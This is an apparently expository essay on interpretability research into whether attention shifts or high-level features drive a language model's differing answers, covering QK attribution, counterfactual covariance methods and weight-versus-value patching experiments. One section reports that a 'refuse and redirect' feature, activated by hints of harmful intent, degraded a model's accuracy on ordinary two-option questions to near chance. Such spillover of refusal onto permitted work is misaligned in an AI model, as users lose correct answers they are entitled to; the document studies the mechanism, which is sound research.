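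Some failures also involved a second task. After the examples "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model had to complete "Bluesmobile", a film car made by Dodge, and answered "America". Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile, so the second example fits both "name the maker" and "name the country". With ambiguous examples like this, the heads for makers were less active and the heads for countries were more active.

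Most of these prompts differ too much to count as minimal pairs. Activating the heads recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, so they explain only part of the behaviour. The strength of a head's output depends on both where the head attends and what it copies, so a weaker output could result from a shift in attention.

### Whether features are the right units

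Standards for deciding whether a network represents a concept are useful only if the network has states that correspond to concepts. There is good evidence that many properties correspond to directions in activation space, but this doesn't mean that the whole computation consists of directions with meanings a person could name.

One reason for doubt is that different sets of features can often explain the same behaviour. A model could answer the four questions about bananas and strawberries using one feature for the fruit and one for the colour, or a separate feature for each of the four combinations. Both descriptions predict the same answers to those questions and differ only on new ones. In Bolik and colleagues' shovel experiment, latents for the noun disappeared when adjectives were added, which suggests that sparse autoencoders don't reliably show which description is right.

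A network may also behave as if it had a concept without representing it in any particular state. A chess program can choose a move because a long search found that the move leads to better positions, even though no single state represents that reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. A language model might likewise answer questions about fruit through many small associations, with no state that stands for "the colour fits". It would respond consistently to minimal pairs even though it had no feature for a researcher to find.

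Other internal states may be important to the computation without describing anything in the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and the counter's value makes sense only to someone who knows what the program is doing. Labelling such a state by the inputs that activate it most strongly would probably be misleading.

The reply is that a description can explain and predict behaviour without covering the whole network. Yetman gives the example of a squirrel that keeps finding its way to a bird feeder despite new obstacles. An explanation in terms of individual nerve cells would differ for each route, whereas one that attributes a goal and a sense of space to the squirrel covers them all. Similarly, a description of Llama in terms of its task heads leaves much of the model's behaviour unexplained but helps predict which prompts will fail.

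Grouping inputs can be useful even if the groups don't match the network's own units. If a model's internal states are similar within each group and clearly different between groups, researchers can test its behaviour group by group instead of one input at a time. But a description fitted to familiar inputs may fail on new ones. So if researchers found a proposed feature for "the colour fits the fruit" using only bananas and strawberries, it should also predict the model's answers about limes and plums.

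## What makes attention shift

A transformer computes its attention weights from fixed matrices and the vectors in the residual stream. If a head gives a position 10% of its attention in one run and 40% in another, at least one of the vectors used to compute those weights must differ. An explanation that ends with a shift in attention is therefore incomplete. In a minimal pair, the original cause is always the changed token. The two accounts differ on what happens between that token and the head. The head may respond to the token itself, such as an 8 where there was a 1, or to a high-level feature that earlier layers computed from the token and its context.

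### Heads that respond to tokens or to meanings

Trained models contain heads of both kinds. Claude 3.5 Haiku's tokenizer splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", and *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes an early head that attends from the second token to the first. The features behind this attention identify only the two tokens. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Changing 1986 to 1987 in a prompt should therefore change this head's attention, but hardly anyone would conclude that the model has a concept separating those years.

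A head in the middle layers of the same model responds to geography. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and state that all are in a certain country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four, which it could not do from spelling alone.

The cause of a shift may also be invisible in the text. In a passage about Zambia, this head gave 87% of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an ordinary "a". An earlier head had copied information to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, and the resulting Zambia feature drew the attention. When Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention to "a" fell to 8%. The median was 27% when they substituted each of the other 51 African countries, so the mismatch between countries explains only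 part of the original 87%.

Heads that copy earlier text divide similarly. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which attend to the next token to be copied, from concept induction heads, which attend to the end of the next word. When the researchers disabled the token heads in Llama-2-7B, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words. Disabling the concept heads damaged translation but left verbatim copying intact. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy. Because these experiments disabled whole heads, they show what each group contributes but not which features direct its attention.

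### Splitting a score into pairs of features

QK attribution, the method Kamath and colleagues used, measures how much each pair of features contributes to an attention score. It assumes that a head attends from one token to another because of features present in both, and that most features have no effect on a given head. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) states this assumption explicitly.

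The first step is to write the vectors at the querying position $i$ and the attended position $j$ as sums of features, which a sparse autoencoder supplies:

$$x_i = \sum_m p_m f_m + e_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n r_n f_n + e_j$$

Here $f_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, and $p_m$ and $r_n$ are the strengths of the features at the two positions. The terms $e_i$ and $e_j$ contain everything else, including what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Putting both sums into the formula for the attention score and multiplying out gives

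$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} p_m\, r_n\, c_{mn} + \text{terms with } e_i \text{ or } e_j, \qquad c_{mn} = \frac{f_m W_Q W_K^{\top} f_n^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The number $c_{mn}$ measures how strongly this head responds when feature $m$ is in the query and feature $n$ is in the key. If it is negative, the pair lowers the score. The last step is to rank the terms by size.

Suppose a head can attend from the word "yellow" back to "banana". The query contains a "yellow" feature with strength 2 and an "adjective" feature with strength 1. The key contains "banana" with strength 3 and "noun" with strength 1.

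| Query feature | Key feature | Interaction $c_{mn}$ | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow (2) | banana (3) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| adjective (1) | noun (1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| yellow (2) | noun (1) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| adjective (1) | banana (3) | 0 | 0 |

The score is 3.6. If "red" replaces "yellow", also with strength 2, and red interacts with banana at −0.4 and with noun at 0.1, the first contribution becomes −2.4. The others stay the same, so the score falls to −1.8. If the only competing token has a score of 1, the weight on "banana" drops from 93% to 6%. In the ranking, the whole drop is attributed to the combination of colour and fruit.

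The same calculation could help with the Tylenol prompts. The key at the number cannot represent the dose as dangerous, because the drug's name comes later. So if the colon attends more to 8000 than to 1000 because the model represents that danger, the danger feature must be in the query. If a top-ranked pair instead combined a general "number" feature in the query with a "large number" feature in the key, that would point to a low-level cause.

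### Why earlier graphs missed the cause

Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs, introduced in its online research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, left out how attention weights are calculated. An attribution graph is a diagram of one run of a model. Its nodes are features, and its edges measure how much one feature contributes to another. The researchers treated every attention weight as a constant because each head's output then becomes a simple weighted sum. The graphs could therefore show what a head had copied but not why it had attended to that position.

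When the model completed "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph contained a direct edge from "Sally" in the text to "Sally" in the answer. It didn't show that "Sally" had followed "Aunt" earlier in the text. The researchers called their graphs "essentially useless" for the many prompts where the important step was the model's choice of which position to attend to.

Kamath and colleagues added head loadings, which measure how much each head contributed to an edge, and QK attribution, which explains why that head attended where it did. The number of routes an edge can take grows exponentially with the number of layers it skips, so they connected features only between neighbouring layers. The drawback is that contributions through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

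### Names and opposites

In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that copied the name used a feature for names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had produced that feature at the "Sally" token by attending back to "Aunt". QK attribution explains this earlier attention by a match between a "first name" feature in the query and a feature in the key for titles that precede names.

A single attention score can have several causes. For example, after "Aunt Mary Sue", the model completes a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that one contribution to the score came from features for a particular word, with "Mary" in the query and "token after Mary" in the key. Another came from a feature for a meaning, names of aunts and uncles, which was present in both the query and the key. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature, contributed little, so the two causes worked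 largely independently. The attention heads involved also had a general tendency to attend to names.

In another prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to give the opposite of "petit" in French and answered "grand". A small group of heads carried the change from small to large. When the researchers weakened "opposite" features in the queries of these heads, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Weakening "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. The "opposite" features thus influenced what the heads did with "petit", although the word itself stayed the same.

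### Correct answers and harmful requests

Multiple-choice questions provide stronger evidence that a high-level feature can direct attention. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The heads that carried "B" to the answer attended to a position with a "correct answer" feature. They attended to this feature to some extent in any context, and more strongly when the query contained a feature for needing to answer a multiple-choice question.

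To test this, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B and, in some runs, added it to those of A or C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's answer supported the mechanism. If the question asked instead about the end of the American Civil War, this mechanism would shift attention from B to C because the "correct answer" feature had moved, even though the options were unchanged. How the model identifies the correct option is less clear. The feature seems to combine information about 1945 with information about the end of World War II, but much of its input came from parts of the activations that the autoencoder couldn't explain.

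This cannot be the only way models answer such questions. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a left-to-right model cannot mark the correct option while reading it if the question comes afterward. Yet some Llama models were at least 90% accurate in both orders, and nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer in each. The post acknowledges that a list of heads does not fully describe a mechanism, and that models may still use a "correct answer" feature when the question comes first.

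The same heads could also respond to different features in the two orders. Luger and colleagues found that one of the answer-selecting heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku is also active in sentiment classification and in dialogues between two speakers. In each case, query features indicating that the model was about to produce certain content matched key features for that content. They suspect that the head does the same thing in all these cases, but they have examined only a few examples and do not have a precise description of the behaviour.

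High-level features can also draw attention away from the correct answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment with 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered perfectly. When the researchers preceded each question with a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases, so the model mostly still represented the right option as correct. But the heads that normally attended to that option often no longer did.

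The cause was a feature in the query that the researchers call "refuse and redirect", because it is usually active when the model detects a harmful request and offers an alternative. It interacted negatively with "harm detection" features in the keys, which lowered the attention scores. Weakening this feature restored accuracy to 93%, and so did weakening it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. The second intervention is more informative because the feature can still affect the rest of the network.

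An accuracy of 48.1% is close to guessing between two options, so harmful intent seems to disrupt how the model selects an answer more than it makes the model reliably choose the wrong one. The account of the keys is also incomplete, because weakening "harm detection" on the correct option did not consistently restore the right answer, while strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, but in this case two nearly identical inputs produce different answers because high-level features shift the model's attention.

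### Bananas and sums

"The color of a banana is yellow?" and "The color of a banana is red?" are identical until the colour word. As with Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob, any difference in what a head contributes from "banana" must come from its attention weights.

In the yellow run, the "correct answer" feature received input from a feature for "plausible properties of things". In the red run, the feature for false statements received input from one for "discordant statements". Both routes led to fairly general noun features and some banana features at the word "banana". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to recall that bananas are yellow and then compare yellow with the stated colour, but they saw no clear evidence of this.

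Concordance heads carried information from "banana" to the colour word when the colour fitted, and discordance heads did so when it did not. QK attribution showed that pairing yellow with banana raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads. Pairing red with banana had the reverse effect. In both cases, the comparison took place in the attention score. The heads then wrote a feature for plausibility or discordance, which later layers converted into a feature for a correct or false statement.

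To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues edited only these heads' queries on the yellow prompt, weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind also flipped the answer, and scaling several had a stronger effect.

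Changing the model's answer from "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took larger edits than changing it from "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several checks may have to succeed before the model accepts a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. Similarly, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 because the number is far too large, without working out the product.

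Some of the same heads also distinguished "18+5=23?", which the model answered "Yes", from "18+6=23?", which it answered "No". They attended from "23" to the 5 or the 6. The query contained a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5, as 18 and 23 are. This feature raised the concordance heads' attention scores when paired with a 5 and lowered them when paired with a 6, with the opposite effect in the discordance heads. There was again no clear evidence that the model calculated the sum and then compared it with 23. This pair isolates attention less well than the banana pair because the heads attend to the token that changed, so the information they can copy changes too.

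These results support part of each account. Attention carries the difference between the banana prompts, as the attention account predicts, and the "correct answer" feature near the end of the prompt does not cause the heads to shift. But other features do cause the shift, and the model represents correctness afterwards. The strict attention account, on which no high-level feature is involved, is therefore wrong for this pair.

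It is less clear how high-level the causes are. A feature for the word "yellow" could produce the same attention as a feature for the colour. Asking the question in French would help distinguish them, because a feature tied to the English word should then be inactive. The model uses the same heads for fruit and arithmetic, which suggests that they perform a fairly general check for whether two things match. But Kamath and colleagues call this conclusion preliminary and say they don't yet know how many kinds of property the heads can check.

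In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) used thousands of prompts to find related heads in four small open models. The models judged solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", in which one or both totals could be wrong. Heads that the researchers call "consistency heads" attended strongly between the digits of the two totals when those digits matched, as they would if both totals were wrongly given as 16. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was about 12% when both totals had the same error, compared with about 60% when only one was wrong.

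Replacing the outputs of six consistency heads with their outputs on a single-error prompt made the model much better at detecting the double error. All four models could calculate the sum correctly, but a probe could read the result only in later layers, after the heads had compared the digits. Adding a late-layer state to the first layer raised Qwen's accuracy on double errors by about 81 percentage points, so Qwen could use the result when it was available early enough.

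In these models, attention shifts according to a low-level property, whether two digits are the same. Minimal pairs that compared correct solutions with solutions containing one error would show a consistent difference, but "correctness" would be the wrong name for it. The heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku must respond to something more abstract, because no digit match distinguishes 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

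### Finding the causes with counterfactual pairs

QK attribution needs a set of features that someone has already trained an autoencoder to find. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, use counterfactual pairs instead. For each query $q$, they take a key $k_+$ that matches it in one property and a key $k_-$ that does not, and keep the other properties the same. They then average the products of the query's entries with each key's entries and subtract:

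$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k_{+}^{\top}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k_{-}^{\top}\right]$$

This is a difference of means for interactions between two vectors. Suppose the first entry of each vector is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second encodes something unrelated. Matching keys then give an average product of 1 in the first entry, and mismatched keys give −1. If the second entry averages 0.3 in both conditions, the subtraction removes it:

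$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.3\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

In real attention heads, the relevant directions seldom line up with single entries in the query and key vectors, so Lee and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a standard method for breaking a matrix into its main directions. This gives one set of directions for queries, a matching set for keys, and an estimate of how many relevant directions there are.

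Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a single attention head that they had trained themselves. The head received 16 vectors, each containing two hidden codes and a label, and a further vector that repeated the codes of one of the 16. It had to find the match and report its label. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each code as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. With too few, the codes overlapped and the method did not separate them. When the researchers swapped the parts of two keys that encoded both codes, all the attention moved from the original position to the new one. Swapping random parts of the same size moved much less attention.

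Some attention heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. The method found a single direction for each of five categories. Exchanging this category information between two keys moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal far more effectively than random exchanges did. Some attention stayed where it was, so the heads must also use properties that the method did not find.

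The other experiment used prompts that place nine objects in labelled boxes and ask which box contains one of them, such as the jam. A head could find the right box from the jam's place in the list or from the word "jam" itself. To isolate the effect of the word, Lee and colleagues compared each prompt with a copy in which "pen" replaced "jam". Order took up two or three dimensions, and the object's identity took up nine or ten. Changing either moved some attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it. The directions for order also worked for objects that the researchers had not used to find them. The researchers repeated the experiments on a Qwen model and found more heads of both kinds.

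These interventions are good evidence that the directions control attention, because random directions in the box experiment had almost no effect. But the choice of pairs still limits what they can show about what the directions represent. A researcher has to choose the property in advance, and Lee and colleagues warn that a property defined by people may not match the units the model uses. For example, their toy head had divided each code into smaller independent parts. They also measured changes in attention, not in the model's answers.

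### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains one attention score at a time, so it does not directly account for competition between positions. Kamath and colleagues can also calculate the scores for other positions, but they have to search by hand for the ones that matter. Through competition alone, a head could attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise. Luger and colleagues say that their analysis of individual pairs of positions would miss this.

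*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the competition between positions for a head's attention. Its method divides the vectors that a head receives into contributions from earlier parts of the network along each of the head's main query-key directions. It removes the most important contributions one by one and recalculates the weights across all positions until the head no longer attends to the chosen token. The removed contributions are a set of causes of that attention weight.

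Only some of these causes have a recognisable meaning. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each cause using the texts where it was strongest, then checked whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. It did for 63% of the causes in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. This is a lenient test, intended to separate consistent patterns from noise, so the share with a precise high-level meaning is probably smaller.

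The causes of attention shifts also depended on how a prompt was worded. When models had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name, the causes depended strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on smaller changes in wording in Pythia. Across languages, a model often used the same heads, but different signals directed them. A model's use of the same head in two prompts is therefore weak evidence that the same concept directed the head's attention in both.

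Another problem is that known features don't explain every part of a score. Lee and colleagues could attribute some of the scores in the box experiment to order and identity, but a visible part remained unexplained in their example. In the experiment on harmful requests, unexplained parts of the activations interacted with the "refuse and redirect" feature in ways the researchers could not describe. Newer tools include attention in the graphs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built them from simpler units that replace the attention heads. Luger and colleagues note that the query-key part of these units is still hard to interpret because it can involve many dimensions at once.

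The parts of a model's activations that the autoencoder does not capture matter most when a study fails to find something. The edits to the banana prompt are direct evidence that colour features in the query can change the answer. The failure to find a separately computed "yellow" is weaker evidence that the model did not compute one, because it could have represented the banana's usual colour in those uncaptured parts.

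## Experiments that separate where a model looks from what it reads

QK attribution explains why a head attended to a token, but not how much that attention contributed to the difference between two answers. To measure that, researchers have to change the attention weights and the values separately and see how each change affects the answer.

The experimenter runs two inputs, A and B, that produce different answers, and saves the attention weights and value vectors of every head. The experimenter then reruns A three times, substituting (a) only the attention weights from B, (b) only the value vectors from B, and (c) both. Run (a) changes how much each head attends to each position, and run (b) changes the information it receives from those positions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that freezing the attention weights separates every path through the weights from the paths through the values.

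### The share of the difference recovered

Let $L$ be the logit difference, for example the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The share that a swap recovers is

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{swapped}} - L_A}{L_B - L_A}$$

A share of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and a share of 1 means A now gets the same logit difference as B. This score is common in activation patching. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) uses it on a small transformer that predicts a property of elliptic curves from data about prime numbers. The primes whose patches changed the prediction most were not the ones that received the most attention.

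The earlier example of a head with two tokens shows how the shares work. The weights change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7, and the value at the "yes" token falls from 2 to 1.

| Weights from | Values from | Output | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.8 | 0% |
| B | A | −0.8 | 84% |
| A | B | 0.1 | 37% |
| B | B | −1.1 | 100% |

The shares recovered by the weights and by the values add up to 121%. They overlap because the value at the "yes" token matters less once the head attends mostly to the "no" token. In other cases the shares add up to less than 100%, because a change in weights has its full effect only if the values change too.

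One remedy is to average the results of the two possible orders, changing the weights first or the values first. This is the Shapley method from game theory for dividing a joint result, and it gives the weights 74% and the values 26%. The shares now add up to 100%, but only because the method splits the overlap equally by convention.

### What each account predicts

If the attention account is right, B's weights should recover most of the difference and B's values very little. The simplest form of the feature account predicts the reverse, because the vectors that heads copy would contain the concept in only one of the two runs.

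If B's weights recover almost none of the difference, even when swapped in at every layer, a shift in attention is not enough to explain the difference for that pair. Recovering nearly all of it is less conclusive, because the model computed B's weights from vectors that could contain a high-level feature, and that feature may still be responsible. In the persuasion experiments, for example, copying the main head's weights also copies the effect of the direction that controls where the head attends. Sun and colleagues found that earlier heads write this direction after reading persuasive keywords.

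If the values account for a large share of the effect, the result is also ambiguous, because the copied vectors might differ in whether they represent danger or only in which digit they record.

### Why the shares can mislead

Values in later layers depend on where earlier heads attended, so the same effect can appear to come from the attention weights in one run and from the values in the other. If the experimenter pastes in B's saved values in run (b), those values include the effects of B's earlier shifts in attention, which then appear to come from the values. If the experimenter pastes in B's attention weights in run (a) and lets the model recompute its values, the same effects appear to come from the weights.

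Other parts of the network can also compensate for an edit. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, while it named the letter in one panel of a picture. They stopped the heads that normally read the letter from attending to the image, and the model still gave the same answer in 88.2% of cases, because information about the letter had also reached tokens earlier in the text. Blocking both routes reduced this to 2.6%. When an edit changes few answers, the model may therefore have a second route, and the first may still be important.

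The inputs must align token by token. A head has one attention weight for each position it can attend to, so the weights from a prompt of 31 tokens don't fit a prompt of 30. Pasting a run's own attention weights back into that run is a simple check on the code. When Gupta and colleagues did this before swapping weights between two versions of a model, the logits matched the originals to four decimal places.

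Results for single heads can depend on which inputs the researcher pairs. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, repeated a patching experiment with four random pairings of the same prompts. Each time, between 15 and 23 of 42 components had a significant effect, but only 14 had one in all four pairings. Most of the components that had a significant effect in only some pairings were single heads with tiny effects.

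### The test applied to the Tylenol prompts

The published readings for the Tylenol prompts aren't enough to settle this, and none of the experiments described below uses those prompts. The following thought experiment therefore uses invented numbers.

Suppose both prompts end with "Should I see a doctor? Answer yes or no." The logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" is −2 with 500 mg and +4 with 8000 mg, a difference of 6. The experimenter reruns the 500 mg prompt, replacing either the attention weights or the values in every head and layer with those from the 8000 mg prompt.

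With three-digit tokens, 8000 takes one more token than 500, so the prompts don't align. The experimenter can treat the number as a block by adding up the attention weights on its tokens and using the weighted average of their values, so that each prompt has one weight and one value for the number. A shift of attention from "800" to the final "0" would then count as a change in value. The attention weights computed at the number's own tokens have no exact counterpart in the other prompt and would have to stay as they are. Comparing 1000 mg with 8000 mg would avoid these problems.

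| Possible result | Logit difference, weights only | Logit difference, values only |
|---|---|---|
| Weights carry it | +3.4 (90%) | −1.4 (10%) |
| Values carry it | −1.4 (10%) | +3.4 (90%) |
| Both must change | −1.0 (17%) | −1.0 (17%) |

If the attention weights caused the difference in responses, the model would recommend a doctor for 500 mg when its heads were made to attend as they do for 8000 mg. That result would strongly support the moderate attention account. It would not show whether the model had represented the danger at "Tylenol" or later and used this representation to direct its attention. QK attribution on the most important heads would be the natural next step.

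If the values carried the difference between the two responses, a shift in attention would not be enough to explain it for this pair. The experimenter could then swap the values at the number alone, and afterwards only those from "Tylenol" onwards. The number comes before the drug's name, so the values there can contain its size but not the danger. If swapping them recovered most of the difference, the model must have passed mainly the number to later positions and worked out its answer there. If swapping the values from "Tylenol" onwards recovered most of it, the model could have combined the dose with the drug at those positions, or it might only have passed the number through them.

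A single head could produce the last row. Suppose its weight on the number rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the value there rises from 1 to 5, while all other values are zero. Its output rises from 0.1 to 2.5. Either change alone would raise the output to 0.5, which is only 17% of the way. Reading the two shares separately would suggest that neither the weights nor the values matter much, although the head produces the entire difference.

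One could also measure the activation along the "afraid" vector at the colon in the same runs, since the formula works for any quantity that differs between the two prompts. If the 8000 mg weights raised "afraid" but left the answer unchanged, that activation would not determine the answer.

### When the text that the heads read changes

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, avoided the alignment problem by using prompts of constant length. Each prompt contains 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 As and a fixed cue. One prompt has 50 Bs and 150 Cs, and the other has 150 Bs and 50 Cs. The output is the logit for "various" minus the logit for "successful". Neither word is correct, so the experiment measures how the model responds to the count rather than whether it can count.

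Li and colleagues used Pythia-410M, a 2023 model that is very small by current standards. They searched for the attention heads that best explained the response, then swapped only the attention weights or only the values of some of these heads at the last position of the prompt. Their score is the share recovered, but it penalises overshooting, so recovering 130% scores 0.7.

| Order of the symbols | Change in logit difference | Weights only | Values only |
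|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| All Cs first | 1.97 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Alternating, with the surplus at the end | 1.66 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | 3.18 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

The values mattered more than the weights in three of the four orders. With all the Cs first, the heads shifted their attention towards or away from the Cs, and both weights and values had a large effect. The change in the count was the same in every row, so the property a researcher varies doesn't determine whether weights or values carry a difference. The order of the symbols also mattered, as did the heads involved, which differed between rows.

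The scores for the order with all the Cs first are hard to reconcile with another result. When Li and colleagues replaced the whole outputs of the first three heads their search selected for this order, the score was only 0.40, lower than for replacing either the weights or the values alone. If these are the same three heads as in the table, either the two changes partly cancel each other or the scores are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues warn that the two scores can't be added together as separate parts of the effect.

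Some of the heads that Li and colleagues found with symbols also matter for ordinary sentences. In a separate task, the model read 16 reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed, and said which state had more support. Disabling eight heads selected using only symbol prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads. However, they separated weights from values only for the symbols.

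Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, tested larger models on a more realistic task. They gave each model a set of rules, such as those for vegan cooking, and a retrieved text that either supported the rules or conflicted with them. One conflicting text was a classic tiramisu recipe with eggs and mascarpone. Across nine models, about 26% of answers followed the rules when the text conflicted with them, compared with 73% to 78% for two kinds of supportive text.

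In four of these models, Jiang and colleagues reran the conflicting prompt, replacing its attention weights, values or both with those from the supportive prompt near the start of the reply. They then measured how far the model's preference moved back towards answers that followed the rules. The table gives each result as a share of the effect of swapping both.

| Model | Weights only | Values only |
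|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.1% | 68.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.2% | 67.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 12.1% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.5% | 82.6% |

The shares for the weights and the values add up to between 77% and 91%, so some of the effect required both changes. When Jiang and colleagues swapped only what the heads took from the retrieved text, the share for the weights rose to 25.7% in Llama-3-8B and 17.7% in Gemma-3-12B, but the values still had the larger share in both models. Attention was only part of the mechanism. In Gemma, swapping both weights and values moved the preference by 2.2, while replacing the entire residual stream at that position moved it by 5.0.

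These prompts share a task and rules but are not minimal pairs, because the retrieved texts contain different sentences. In the symbol experiment, at least 100 of the 200 symbols have to change. Both designs give the heads a lot of new content to copy, which favours the values. A pair that differs in one token gives them less new content to copy.

### When the model chooses among things already in the prompt

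Attention weights matter more when the relevant content is the same in both runs and the model has to select from it. In the persuasion experiments, restoring only the main head's attention weights had about 89% of the effect of restoring its whole output. The answer options were the same with and without the persuasive appeal, so the head could copy any of them in either run.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found a similar pattern when models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Some of their examples were ambiguous. If the task is to give the past tense, "make: made" identifies it, but "let: let" fits the task of repeating the word equally well. The more a model relies on the clear examples, the more likely it is to find the right task.

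Wang and colleagues ran the same prompt twice, once normally and once with attention between the examples blocked, so that the model processed each example without information from the others. Because the text was identical, every token in one run aligned with the same token in the other. The researchers then paired the queries and keys from each run with the values from each run, which gave four combinations.

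They measured the result through a function vector, the sum of the outputs of certain heads at the last token. Adding this vector to a prompt without examples can make a model perform the task. Let $F(1,0)$ be the accuracy of the vector with queries and keys from the normal run and values from the blocked run, and let the other combinations follow the same pattern. The contribution of the queries and keys is then

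$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\right]$$

This is the average over both orders described above. Wang and colleagues counted a contribution as active if it raised accuracy by at least five percentage points. They tested six Gemma and Llama models on different tasks and with different numbers of examples.

| Active contribution | Ambiguous tasks | Ordinary tasks |
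|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys only | 93 | 25 |
| Both | 53 | 12 |
| Values only | 3 | 5 |
| Neither | 31 | 48 |
| Total settings | 180 | 90 |

On ambiguous tasks, the queries and keys contributed in 146 of 180 settings and the values in 56. On ordinary tasks, letting the examples exchange information through either the queries and keys or the values often made little difference.

The attention weights seem to depend on how informative an example is. With ten examples of the past-tense task, the share of attention on the clear ones rose from 32% to 61% when the examples could exchange information. There was some preference for clear examples even in the blocked run. When Wang and colleagues replaced the keys of ambiguous examples with keys from clear ones, the preference disappeared, and attention again depended mainly on position. The keys must therefore contain something that distinguishes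 the two kinds of example. That could be a high-level feature such as "this example identifies the task", but in the past-tense task it could also just be whether the two words are the same.

Gupta and colleagues ran the same prompt through two versions of a model and separately swapped the attention weights and the values between them. Swapping the attention weights again had the larger effect. As in the other two studies, the text available to the heads was the same, or nearly the same, in both runs.

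### Weights and values at different stages of one answer

Gandikota and colleagues showed that the same answer can depend on weights at one stage and values at another. Their images were strips of panels, each with a shape and a letter. In one run, they asked Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, which letter was inside one shape, such as the star. They then edited this run by copying in information from another run with a different image and question. They designed each pair of runs so that every kind of information they might copy would lead the model to a different letter.

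| Stage | Copied from the other run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the panel | Queries of 8 heads | Looks for the other question's shape in 81.0% of cases |
| Finding the panel | Keys of 8 heads | Uses the other image's layout in 83.1% |
| Finding the panel | Both | Picks the other run's panel in 95.0% |
| Finding the panel | Image values read by 16 heads | Answer unchanged in 95.4% |
| Passing on the location | Values of 16 heads | Picks the other run's panel in 87.5% |
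| Looking back at the panel | Queries of 32 heads | Picks the other run's panel in 74.0% |
| Reading the letter | Image values read by the same 32 heads | Gives the other image's letter in 93.7% |

Swapping queries and keys separately showed that the queries carried what the question asked for and the keys carried where each shape was. Swapping the attention weights would have hidden this difference. Swapping the image values had almost no effect when the model was finding the panel, because the heads took only a location from them and each panel has the same location in both images.

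A researcher who tested only the heads that find the panel would conclude that the attention weights carry the difference, while one who tested only the heads that pass on the location would conclude that the values do. Each conclusion would be correct for the heads tested but wrong for the model as a whole.

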